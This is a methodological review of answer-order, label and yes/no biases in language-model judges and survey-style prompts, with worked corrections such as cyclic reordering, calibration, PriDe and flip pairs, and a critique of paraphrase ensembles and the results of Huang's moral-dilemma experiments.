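Recent papers seem to disagree about whether language-model judges still have position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found that they favoured the first answer on average and kept 64.8 percent of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertising, eight judges failed the swap test in 31.4 percent of cases on average, and even the most stable one failed in 24.4 percent. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research ideas, ten judges kept between 70.6 and 92.5 percent of their verdicts, while the older GPT-4o kept 45 percent. But *Cheap, Consistent,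 Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. It remains in eight typed decision models, a cheaper type of judge.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* counts only changes beyond chance, while a simple rate of kept verdicts is also affected by random changes. A judge that tossed a coin would keep only half of its verdicts after a swap, despite having no position bias. Real judges are also somewhat random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical comparisons ten times at temperature zero and found one judge inconsistent on about 21 percent of them and another on about 7.5 percent. The age of the judges probably matters too, since those in *PRIMEAPE* include small, older models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

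Ties complicate the comparison further. *mimeo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra Pro kept 72 percent of its verdicts on the quality of answers in one experiment, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro kept 32 percent. Because these judges could call a tie, the rate expected by chance depended on how often each judge called one, and was not 50 percent.

The way researchers read a verdict can also exaggerate position bias. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined judges that sometimes begin with other words before giving a verdict. If researchers ignore those words and compare the probabilities of the two labels as the first token, they usually get the answer that was shown first. In 924 such comparisons, swapping the answers changed the result 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when the judge wrote its response in full. Judge accuracy hardly changed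 in most conditions, so checking only accuracy would not reveal the problem. First-token readings are common in survey research on language models, so some of the order effects reported there may be exaggerated for the same reason.

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still show position bias, because picking from a list of possible scores is itself a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found this bias in all six judges it tested. Position bias can also change which model ranks first. *OSCAR* (2026) analyzed MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. Claude-v1 ranked first when the analysis ignored position, but GPT-4 ranked first after it adjusted for position, which matched the ranking from human votes.

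### Averaging over orderings

The most direct correction is to ask the question in several orders and follow each option wherever it goes. If there are M orderings, the corrected probability of option X is

P(X) = (1/M) × the sum over orderings of P(the letter that X has in that ordering)

Using every order of n options takes n! model calls per question, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. A *cyclic* set takes only n. With options W, X, Y and Z, the four orders are WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY. Every option appears once in each position and once with each letter, so both position bias and option-label bias cancel if they don't depend on the content. However, the set doesn't balance which options are next to each other. X comes directly after W in three of the four orders and never directly after Y or Z.

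With two options, both methods take two calls. Suppose a model gives X a probability of .70 when X is listed first as A, and .50 when X is listed second as B. The log-odds are .85 and 0. Their average, .42, is the estimate of the stance and converts back to a probability of .60. Half their difference, also .42, is the combined effect of position and label. Averaging the probabilities also gives .60 because this effect is mild.

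Separating the two pulls requires another prompt, in which X is listed first but labelled B. If X gets .55 there, the log-odds fall from .85 to .20. Half of that drop, .32, is the pull towards the label A, which leaves .10 for the pull towards the first position. The additive model then predicts that X will get .66 when listed second and labelled A. A very different result would mean that the pulls don't simply add up.

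Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* (2026) that the same calculation works for judges if their position bias is equally strong in both orders. They also show that judges should be free to call a tie, because when a judge has to pick a winner, a mild preference looks the same as a mixture of clear preferences and ties.

A researcher with many answers to rank need not always pay for both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, each time seeing the first-named answer first. If each answer has a fixed quality score, and the log-odds of a win equal the difference in scores plus a pull b towards first place, the three log-odds are

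(X − Y + b) + (Y − Z + b) + (Z − X + b) = 3b

The scores cancel, so three calls are enough to find the bias. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for when such a set of comparisons can reveal the bias. They also show that averaging the probabilities from the two orders generally gives results that no single set of quality scores can reproduce, so they remove the bias from the log-odds before ranking the answers.

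### Estimating the preference from an empty question

Measuring the model's bias toward each answer once and dividing it out takes less computation than asking every question several times. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this in *Calibrate Before Use*, using an input with no content. They gave GPT-3 two example film reviews, one labelled Negative and one labelled Positive, and then asked for the label of "N/A". The model gave Positive a probability of 61.8 percent, although "N/A" supports neither label.

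If p is the probability of an answer to a real question and c is its probability for the empty input, the corrected score is

p / c

and the model's answer is the option with the highest score. If a real review gets .70 for Positive and .30 for Negative, dividing by .618 and .382 gives 1.13 and .79. Rescaling them to add up to one lowers the probability of Positive to .59. Zhao and colleagues averaged c over three empty inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a missing word, and no text at all. This adds three calls for each prompt template, no matter how many questions use it.

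Their labels were words, but a researcher could apply the same method to letters by keeping the letters and replacing the question and the text of each option with "N/A". The result would include the effect of position as well as the effect of the label, since A would still come first.

The correction raised accuracy on most of their tasks, by up to 30 percentage points. Without any worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic rose from 43.9 to 73.9 percent. The size of the gain depended on the empty input. In a sentiment test with one example, accuracy was 66.5 percent without correction, 69.1 percent when the empty input was "the", and 79.4 percent when it was "the man". These inputs are equally meaningless, so there is no obvious way to choose between them without knowing some correct answers. The generic correction for yes/no bias that Bhatt and Ivanova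 tested also used no real question, and it often overshot.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues estimate the preference from real questions instead. Their method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two quantities:

P(letter i) ∝ r(letter i) × q(option shown at letter i)

Here r is the preference for the letter, including its usual place in the list, and q is the corrected probability of the option's content. The method has four steps:

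1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and ask each one in all n cyclic orders.
2. For each question and letter, average the logarithm of P(letter i) over the orders. Each letter meets every option once, so the contents add the same amount to every letter's average. Converting the averages back and rescaling them gives r for that question.
3. Average r over the sampled questions.
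4. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each letter by its average r, and rescale.

In the example with .70 and .50, A gets .70 in one order and .50 in the other, while B gets .30 and .50. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the square root of each product, which gives .59 for A and .39 for B, or .60 and .40 after rescaling. If the model later gives A a probability of .55 on a new question, dividing by these preferences and rescaling again lowers it to .44, so B becomes the slightly more probable answer.

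PriDe is much cheaper than averaging every question. For 1,000 questions with four options each, and a single template, the number of calls would be:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 1,000 |
| Empty question, three inputs | 1,003 |
| PriDe with 5% of the questions | 1,150 |
| Cyclic orderings | 4,000 |
| All orderings | 24,000 |

These figures apply only if the model returns probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which would increase the computation proportionally.

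Across 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than either kind of averaging when all three used similarly little compute, and it usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. Averaging over cyclic orders also changed some answers in which the model was confident, and it flattened the probabilities, as expected when averaging probabilities that disagree.

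### Where the corrections fail

PriDe and the empty question both apply one estimated preference to many questions, so they can fail if the preference varies. Suppose a model has a preference of .8 for A, in log-odds, on half of the questions and no preference on the rest. A correction of .4 leaves a preference of .4 for A on the first half and creates an equal preference for B on the second. The average preference is now zero, but the log-odds for every question are still off by .4. Averaging over the orderings of each question avoids this error because it cancels the preference separately for each question.

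Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences for particular answer letters tend to be similar across subjects, and that estimates of these preferences from 2 percent of the questions were close to those from 20 percent. Using an estimate from one subject to correct another still reduced the bias, but it could lower accuracy slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend making a new estimate when the subject changes.

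A bias can show up on only some questions even if the underlying pull is the same on all of them. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges compared texts by how easy they were for students, and swapping the texts changed their verdicts mostly when the two were similar in difficulty. A constant pull would produce this pattern because it reverses only weak preferences. A pull of .42 in log-odds, for example, would reverse an opposing preference of .2 but not one of 2.

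The pull is harder to remove when it depends on the content of the options. Suppose being listed first as A adds .8 to the log-odds of X but only .2 to those of Y. The log-odds of X are then θ + .8 when X is first and θ − .2 when Y is first, with an average of θ + .3. A neutral model (θ = 0) would seem to favour X, with a probability of .57. Researchers can't detect this error from the two answers alone, because a constant pull of .5 and a real stance of .3 would produce the same numbers.

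Such differences are plausible because a language model processes text from left to right. Li points out that the model's processing of each option is based partly on the options before it, but not on those after it. Some options also make sense only in certain places. "None of the above" is an odd first option, and a scale from "very important" to "not important" becomes confusing if its points appear in random order. PriDe explicitly assumes that reordering the options does not change how the model assesses their contents, so it does not solve this problem.

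Saturated answers cause problems for every correction. On the balanced moral dilemmas, one version of the OLMo model chose Case 2 in 99 percent of 50,000 scenarios. As with saturated yes/no answers, asking about one dilemma in both orders would show little except that the pull toward Case 2 was stronger than the model's stance on the dilemma. The rare Case 1 answers were more informative. The model chose Case 1 in 237 dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, and it spared the passengers every time. A few hundred dilemmas would have produced only a handful of these answers. Statistical models of judges have the same problem. Cai and colleagues note that such a model may have no finite estimate when the recorded answers are too one-sided.

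Exact probabilities help only if they are very precise. Suppose a model's estimated preference for A is .99. If A gets .98 on a question, its corrected probability after division is .33, but if A gets .995, it is .67. A change of punctuation might shift the raw probability by those 1.5 percentage points and so reverse the corrected answer.

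## Experiments that vary wording, order and labels together

Suppose a researcher describes a moral dilemma to a language model and asks, "Do you approve of this action? Answer only with yes or no." If the model answers No, the answer may reflect disapproval of the action. It may also reflect a tendency to choose the word No, to choose the last option, or to reject whatever a question proposes. Rewording the question can't separate these explanations as long as No still means disapproval and comes last.

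*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) separated the effects of wording, answer order and labels by varying them all in one experiment. It built on Cheung, Maier and Lieder's finding that models lean towards No on moral dilemmas, using nineteen of their dilemmas word for word and adapting one more. In each dilemma, an action with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. The November revision, called *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and 1.35 million calls. Most of the models ran with several reasoning settings, for 23 configurations in total. Some models refused to answer the two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other eighteen.

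### Flip pairs

A *flip pair* consists of two versions of a question in which opposite answers express the same view. Huang's basic pair changes a single word, from "Do you approve" to "Do you oppose". Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action by answering Yes to the approve question, and p₋ the probability that it supports the action by answering No to the oppose question. Then

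z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance z runs from −1 (the model never supports the action) to +1 (it always does). The pull of the form, b, is positive when it is towards Yes and negative when it is towards No.

Suppose a model says Yes to the approve question with a probability of .30 and Yes to the oppose question with a probability of .10. Then p₊ is .30 and p₋ is .90, so z is .20, meaning the model slightly favours the action, and b is −.60, meaning it leans heavily towards answering No. A researcher who asked only the approve question would see the .30 and conclude that the model was against the action.

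### The word and its position

The pull b still mixes the word No with its place at the end of the prompt. Huang therefore asked both questions with the instruction "yes or no" and again with "no or yes", and calculated

word = ½ (b with Yes first + b with No first)

position = ½ (b with Yes first − b with No first)

A negative word term means a pull towards No, and a negative position term means a pull towards the last option. Huang wrote each of the four combinations in twelve matched phrasings (48 prompts per dilemma) and averaged over the phrasings, so both terms measure only the pull that remains after averaging.

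A large effect remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Its b was −.91 with Yes first and −.48 with No first, which gives a word term of −.70 and a position term of −.21. Huang's estimates imply that, with Yes first, the model answered Yes to about 2 percent of the approve questions and 7 percent of the oppose questions. A paraphrase ensemble built from the approve questions would estimate its support for the actions at 2 percent, while one built from the oppose questions would estimate it at 93 percent. Adding paraphrases to either ensemble would not close this gap.

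The exact size of these effects is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 often gave answers that Huang could not classify as yes or no. Only 43 percent of the planned sets of four matching answers were complete.

### Letters in place of yes and no

In a yes/no question, Yes always affirms what the question proposes and No always rejects it. The word term therefore combines any preference for a word with any preference for affirming or rejecting, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

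To separate these two preferences, Huang asked for a letter, with instructions such as "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". The experiment swapped the letters' meanings in half of the prompts and crossed this change with the approve/oppose wording and the order of the options. Averaging over the eight combinations in different ways gives separate estimates of the stance, the verdict attachment, and the effects of the letter and the position. These estimates rest on only one phrasing per combination, whereas the word and position terms from the yes/no questions are averages over twelve paraphrases.

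These are the results for the eight models that Huang tested with reasoning turned off:

| Model | Word (yes/no) | Position (yes/no) | Verdict (letters) | Letter (letters) | Position (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.40 | −.33 | +.04 | −.05 | −.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −.70 | −.21 | +.04 | −.40 | −.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −.15 | −.13 | −.01 | −.10 | +.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +.11 | −.04 | +.26 | −.07 | −.22 |
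| Claude Opus 5 | −.23 | −.09 | +.05 | −.32 | +.09 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +.01 | +.01 | +.22 | −.08 | +.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | +.03 | −.02 | +.10 | +.06 | −.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −.03 | −.05 | +.42 | −.12 | −.07 |

Positive figures are pulls towards Yes, the first option, the affirmative verdict or the letter A. Negative figures are pulls towards their opposites.

Sonnet 4.5's strong lean was mostly towards the word "no". With letters, it no longer tended to reject what the question proposed, but it leaned towards B whatever B meant. With other labels, it leaned towards "I do not" by .60 and towards the Chinese word for no by .71, although these figures come from only nine and eight dilemmas respectively. These results also weaken the explanation that its yes/no answers reflected indifference. An indifferent respondent might honestly say that they neither approve of an action nor oppose it, but they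 should then reject both questions when answering with letters too.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite pattern. Its yes/no answers looked almost unbiased, but with letters as labels, its attachment to the affirmative verdict was +.42. The estimates imply that it affirmed that it approved of the action in 57 percent of cases and that it opposed the action in 85 percent, a total of 142 percent. Four other pairs of labels gave attachments between +.20 and +.39.

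An earlier version of the study found verdict attachment close to zero in every leading model it tested, but it did not include Luna, Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini, which have the three largest values in the table.

The position terms vary with the answer format. Sonnet 5 had a position pull of −.04 with yes/no answers but −.22 with letter answers, while Opus 5's pull changed direction. A position bias estimated in one format therefore shouldn't be used to correct for bias in another. The estimate can also go out of date. On matching prompts, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank from −.18 in June to −.09 in August under the same model name, while its overall pull towards No stayed at −.27.

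*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a multilingual study of moral judgments, varied the order of alternatives within a question separately from the order of yes and no in the answer instruction. Order effects were small on average. The clearest exceptions came from Mistral, including one that appeared when the order of yes and no changed in a Korean instruction.

The 1.35 million calls make Huang's results look more precise than they are, because they mostly repeat the same eighteen dilemmas. In a simulation based on the data, Huang found that the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 90 percent of the time on average, and much less often for some estimates. Small values in the table therefore deserve little weight. But the largest ones are several times their margins of error, and 20 of the 23 configurations still showed some bias of at least .05 after a correction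 for testing many effects at once.

### What a balanced yes/no test can miss

Huang argues that only neutral labels can expose verdict attachment. A yes/no flip pair can't isolate it, because b also includes the pull of the word. If the two pulls are equal and opposite, b is zero and the test finds no bias. If they don't cancel, the pair can still show that there is a bias, but not its cause.

Two effects may be cancelling each other in Luna. If its attachment of +.42 was also present in the yes/no questions, there would have to be a pull of about −.45, towards the word No, to give a word term of −.03.

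A further experiment by Huang allows a rough check. It used two full questions, one for each of the opposing courses of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +.42 to +.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and Luna's word term went from −.03 to −.29. Subtracting the attachment from the word term gives −.45 for the original questions and −.41 for the new ones, so both results are consistent with a steady pull towards No. The English legal questions in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* showed a comparable shift when yes and no replaced lettered options, though option order may explain part of it.

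Cancellation is a plausible explanation, but the experiments do not establish it. Luna showed almost no pull towards the Chinese word for "no", so its pull towards the English word would have to be specific to that word. The letter prompts also still contained "yes" and "no" as the meanings of the letters.

The further experiment also shows that Luna's +.42 depends heavily on the words "approve" and "oppose". There may be good reasons both to approve of a hard choice and to oppose it, so a model may answer Yes to both. The full questions also strengthened the pull towards No in the other two configurations that Huang tested this way, moving the word term from −.40 to −.58 for Haiku 4.5 and from −.70 to −.85 for Sonnet 4.5.

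Even a hidden verdict attachment need not distort the stance estimate. A pull towards affirming raises support for the action on the approve question and lowers it on the oppose question. If both changes have size c, then

z = (p₊ + c) + (p₋ − c) − 1 = p₊ + p₋ − 1

and c cancels. In the letter experiment, Luna supported the action in 57 percent of the approve questions and 15 percent of the oppose questions. Taking half of the .42 from the first figure and adding it to the second gives 36 percent for both. The stance is −.28 before and after the correction.

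Verdict attachment is therefore mainly a danger for studies that ask in only one direction, such as a safety check that always asks whether to approve something. Averaging over both directions removes it, as it does a pull towards a word, but only if the two questions are true opposites and the pull is equally strong in both. The average also understates strong stances when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as in the earlier log-odds example. The cancellation may not have been exact for Luna, whose balanced stance was −.16 with yes and no and −.28 with letters.

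### Why the bias appears near indifference

The averages in the table depend on the choice of dilemmas. If a model strongly favours one action, a modest pull won't change its answer, so a test made up of such dilemmas would show little bias. To separate the model's bias from the choice of dilemmas, Huang fitted the logistic model described earlier, P = σ((θ ± m)/s), to each configuration. The sign is plus for the approve question and minus for the oppose question, and the stance θ comes from separate ratings of each dilemma. Huang calls the pull m the model's *framing susceptibility* and the scale s its *moral decisiveness*, though a smaller s means a more decisive model.

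With a pull of m = −.1 towards No and s = .1, the model gives:

| Stance θ | Support, approve question | Support, oppose question | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .27 | .73 | −.46 |
| .2 | .73 | .95 | −.22 |
| .5 | .98 | .998 | −.02 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but b almost disappears when the model has a strong stance. A researcher who tested only dilemmas like the one in the last row might call the model unbiased, and then find a large bias on more evenly balanced ones.

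Three configurations had small average word terms, but these arose in different ways. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to indifferent on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which should have made a pull easy to see, but its estimated m was only −.03. The interval ran from −.12 to +.09, so a moderate pull remains possible. Its answers with letters showed a clear verdict attachment.

Gemini 3 Flash, which Huang tested only with reasoning, had an average word term of −.06 but was close to indifferent on just three dilemmas. Its fitted ratio m/s was −1.19, which implies a b of about −.53 at exact indifference. The pull may therefore be strong despite the small average, although this estimate relies on very few informative cases. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive, with an s of .03, that the data were not enough to determine how susceptible it was.

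The scale s differs from the sampling temperature, though the two are easy to confuse. Huang ran every configuration at a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from .03 to .95. For two open-weight models, Huang also estimated the sampling temperature by comparing the sampled answers with the token probabilities. The estimates were 1.00 and .90, close to the setting, while s was .30 and .27.

Huang also tested whether the fitted model could predict the bias on new dilemmas. Using Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, Huang fixed the predictions for ten new stories before looking at any of the yes/no answers to them:

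| Term | Average on the old dilemmas | Prediction for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −.40 | −.44 | −.49 |
| Position | −.33 | −.37 | −.32 |

The predictions were close, but the old average would have been closer for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of .20 for the word term and .39 for the position term. The ten stories also happened to produce averages similar to those of the old ones, so they were not a hard test of whether m and s carry over to a very different set.

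### What reasoning changed

Asking for more reasoning often did not produce it. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5 percent of calls, and Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1 percent. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A comparison between these settings and no reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

When models did reason at length, the largest biases weakened. Sonnet 4.5 typically used 476 reasoning tokens with a similar budget, and its word term shrank from −.70 to −.15 and its position term from −.21 to −.07. The combined pull towards No when Yes came first also shrank substantially in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.

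Reasoning affected some biases more than others. At its maximum setting, Sonnet 4.6's position term fell from −.13 to −.02, but its word term did not clearly change. Huang collected the maximum-setting answers about two weeks after the comparison set, so some of the difference may come from changes in the service. As reasoning increased, Luna's small yes/no pull hardly moved, while its verdict attachment with letters fell from +.42 to +.32 and then to +.22. A study that used only yes and no would have missed this improvement. GPT-5.4 mini became more biased with reasoning. Its word term was +.01 without reasoning, +.18 at the low setting and +.10 at the high one.

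A smaller average can also mean that a model has become more decisive, without resisting the pull any better. With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's word term shrank from −.40 to −.28, and its fitted m shrank by 59 percent. But s shrank slightly more, by 63 percent, so the ratio m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21, and the predicted pull at exact indifference was at least as strong as before. The average shrank because Haiku was close to indifferent on fewer dilemmas, 13 instead of 17. The position ratio shrank from −.91 to −.44, so reasoning seems to have reduced the position pull more directly.

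### Ratings and answers in the model's own words

Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no answers. Huang asked the models to rate how acceptable each action was and, separately, how acceptable the alternative was. If a model rates the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 out of 10, its stance θ is .7 − .4, or .3. A general preference for high numbers raises both ratings, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

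Each stance is an average over 24 prompts, which combine two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, both directions of the scale and both courses of action. The stance typically varied by .10 to .21 between forms, while each configuration's stances covered at least 1.35 points of the range from −1 to +1. Sampling noise accounted for only about 10 percent of the variance between forms in the median configuration, so repeating one prompt would have missed most of the variation.

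The ratings also contained a disagreement that balancing should not remove. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's stance on the action was +.99, while every other configuration's was negative. Its explanations supported the action, and its free-text answers usually favored the better consequences over the rule, so the disagreement looks real rather than the result of a misread scale.

In the free-text test, Huang asked the models to state what they would do in their own words, without using yes, no or a letter. A Claude model and a GPT model then judged which course of action each response chose, if either. The test covered 21 configurations and produced 23,035 responses. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of them.

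The judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses they both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a response had made a choice, never about which action it chose. Swapping the order of the options shown to a judge did not reverse any of these choices. Huang also read 120 difficult responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. When Huang and a judge both found a clear choice, they picked opposite actions only once, but they disagreed more often about whether there was one. With free-text answers, the measurement problem therefore moves to the model that judges them, which seems to have the most trouble deciding when an answer is noncommittal.

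For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text choices across the dilemmas with the ratings and with the balanced yes/no stances. The median correlation was .87 in both cases. The lowest correlation with the yes/no stances was .70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which had the strongest bias towards No. Balancing seems to have recovered much of that configuration's ordering of the dilemmas despite the bias.

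A shift that affects every dilemma equally does not change a correlation. Haiku's ratings and balanced yes/no stances correlated at .88, but its average stance was −.05 in the ratings and −.24 in the yes/no questions. The two measures use different units, so the gap isn't necessarily a bias, but the high correlation can't rule one out.

Agreement between the methods also doesn't prove that a model holds a moral belief. The dilemmas come from published research and may have appeared in the models' training data, and Huang kept the text of each story fixed. A model that had learned a standard response to a familiar story could give that response whether it was asked for a rating, an answer in its own words or answers to a balanced set of yes/no questions. The three methods would then agree, but the response might not predict what the model does when the same conflict appears in an unfamiliar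 situation.

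## What pooling answers over many prompts removes

Ratings, free-text answers and balanced yes/no questions can agree because they share an error, and so can answers to paraphrases of the same question. Researchers average the answers to paraphrases to get a steadier estimate, and they treat the spread of those answers as a sign of how uncertain the model is. Both uses depend on what stays the same across the paraphrases.

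### From one instruction to many

Benchmarks for language models have usually had one fixed instruction per task. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how much the wording of that instruction matters. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an average of more than 200 versions of the instruction for each task. They asked it to rephrase the original for some versions, and to describe the task first and then write new instructions for others. A member of the team checked every version and accepted 90 percent on one benchmark and about 84 percent on another. The study also used a smaller set of hand-written paraphrases, and covered 20 models and 39 tasks.

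Small changes in wording had large effects that were hard to predict. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 percent on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. On 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two correct instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. They therefore recommend reporting a model's average accuracy over many instructions, or its best accuracy if a developer will pick the best instruction anyway.

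Averaging works for quirks like the one with "lacks", which push different models in different directions. But averaging accuracies doesn't correct any answers. A model that always picks the first of four options will score about 25 percent under every instruction if the right answers are spread evenly across the four positions. The average will also be about 25 percent, which describes the model's performance correctly but doesn't remove the bias. The paraphrases also changed only the instruction around each test question. On the harder benchmark, they all came with an example of the answer format, so they shared any error due to that format.

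### Spread as a measure of uncertainty

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, use the spread of the answers instead of their average. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for nine paraphrases of a question, which makes ten versions with the original.
2. Put each version to the model five times, for 50 answers in all.
3. Use a separate model to score how similar in meaning each version is to every other version, and each answer to every other answer.
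4. Draw one of the five answers for each version, calculate an uncertainty score, repeat this 30 times and average the scores.

To get the uncertainty score, they rescale each version's similarities to the ten versions, including itself, so that they add up to one. Call these shares P_x, and the matching shares for the answers P_y. Then

p_i = the sum over k of P_y[i, k] × P_x[k, i]

H = −(the sum over i of p_i log p_i)

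Here p_i is the chance of returning to version i after two random steps, first to a version with a similar answer and then to a version with similar wording. Suppose there are ten versions, and every two have a wording similarity of .9. If all ten answers are identical, H is 2.30. If the answers split evenly between two unrelated replies, H is 2.32, and if all ten are unrelated, it is 2.43. A higher H means the answers vary more.

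The score helps find mistakes. When Song and colleagues compared a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo with a right one, the wrong one had the higher score 70 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the test. Chance would give 50 percent. On MMLU, the figure was 78 percent with five replies to each version and 60 percent with one.

However, ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. Each MMLU prompt consisted of the question, the choices and an instruction to return only the name of the answer. The paper does not mention reordering the choices. A model that picked the first choice in all ten versions would get the lowest possible score in the example above. Song and colleagues similarly criticize methods that repeat a single prompt, because a model that is confidently wrong often repeats its mistake. Paraphrasing helps only when the mistake depends on the wording.

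The theorem they offer in support of paraphrasing has the same limit. It treats the right answer f and the model's answer g as numbers that depend on the question. If the question changes slightly, in ways that leave f unchanged, the variance of g is approximately

σ² × (slope of g)² × sin²(angle between the slopes of f and g)

where σ is the size of the changes. Now let the model be wrong by a constant, so that g = f + c. The two slopes are then identical, the angle is zero and the variance is approximately zero, however large c is.

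### Why close agreement can be misleading

Suppose the form of a set of prompts raises a model's answer from .60 to about .85, and differences in wording add a standard deviation of .03. The average of ten paraphrases has a 95 percent interval from about .83 to .87, and the average of a hundred has one from about .84 to .86. The narrower interval looks more trustworthy, but averaging more paraphrases does not bring the answer closer to .60.

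A strong shared pull can even make paraphrases agree better. If a neutral model's log-odds of answering Yes range from −.5 to +.5 depending on the wording, its probabilities of Yes range from .38 to .62. A pull of 3 towards Yes moves the log-odds to between 2.5 and 3.5, and the probabilities to between .92 and .97. The range of probabilities shrinks from .24 to .05 because probabilities bunch up near 1. A researcher who judged these prompts by their agreement would therefore prefer the biased ones.

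Such pulls do survive averaging in practice. In Huang's moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still leaned strongly towards No after averaging over twelve phrasings.

Repeating a prompt doesn't remove the effect of order either. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports tests in which models always gave their most probable answer, which rules out random sampling as a cause of any change. Reversing the order of the labels still changed 8.5 to 19.5 percent of the classifications, with GPT-5.4 the least affected. Changing the order of the worked examples changed more than 30 percent in Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models. These rates count changes in either direction, so they don't show which position each model prefers.

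### Thirty-two balanced prompts

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They ran five large experiments, three with one design and two with another. In the first design, they listed three sets of five items, such as countries, in a prompt and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They had drawn the sets at random, so there was no general reason for Set 2 to be closer than Set 3.

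They varied five features of the prompt:

- the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- Set 2 came before or after Set 3
- the label B came before or after C, or % before or after *
- the question asked which set was "closer" or which was "farther"
- the model had to explain its answer or give it without an explanation

Every combination makes 32 prompts. With 180 trios of sets, that came to 5,760 prompts per model, and GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 5,447 of them. An unbiased model would average 50 percent in every column of this table:

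| Model | Chose the first option | Chose B over C | Chose % over * |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.2% | 64.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The biases also depended on one another. GPT-4 chose the first option 53.6 percent of the time when the labels were letters and 73.4 percent when they were symbols, so replacing the letters reduced one bias and increased the other. Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first option from 67.9 to 58.3 percent but increased it in GPT-3. When the labels ran A, B, C and the question asked which set was closer, GPT-4 chose B 91.7 percent of the time.

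The second design used single words instead of sets and tested whether a warning would help. Some prompts stated that the researcher had randomised the order and labels, others stated that the researcher had chosen them, and the rest included neither statement. GPT-4 chose the first option about 64 percent of the time in all three conditions. Either statement made Llama 3.1's order bias worse and shifted it towards the second option.

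Brucks and Toubia then pooled the 32 prompts from the first design. Individual prompts varied widely, and the most biased ones produced Set 2 every time. Over all 32, GPT-4 chose Set 2 as closer in 50.01 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 in 50.06 percent. The paper describes this as a majority vote for each trio, but 50.01 percent isn't a possible share of 180 trios. It matches 2,724 of the 5,447 individual answers, so the figure is probably a plain average.

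### Paraphrasing or counterbalancing

This result supports counterbalancing. For every trio, Set 2 came first in half of the prompts and second in the other half, and it had each label equally often. A model that always answered B would therefore have favoured Set 2 in half of the lettered prompts. None of the 32 prompts was an ordinary paraphrase, which changes the vocabulary but keeps the form.

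GPT-4's results in the separate conditions give a rough idea of what less balanced sets of prompts would have left. The first row below is the nearest thing in the design to a paraphrase ensemble, because it mixes prompts with and without an explanation but keeps the question the same:

| Prompts pooled | Set 2 closer, if it were always B | Set 2 closer, if it always came first |
|---|---|---|
| "Closer" only | 79.7% | 70.4% |
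| "Closer" and "farther" equally often | 55.5% | 57.0% |
| Labels and order balanced too | 50% | 50% |

Adding the "farther" questions removes much of the bias because a preference for B now counts against Set 2 half the time. Some bias remains because GPT-4's preferences were stronger when the question asked which set was closer. Balancing the order and labels within each kind of question removes the rest.

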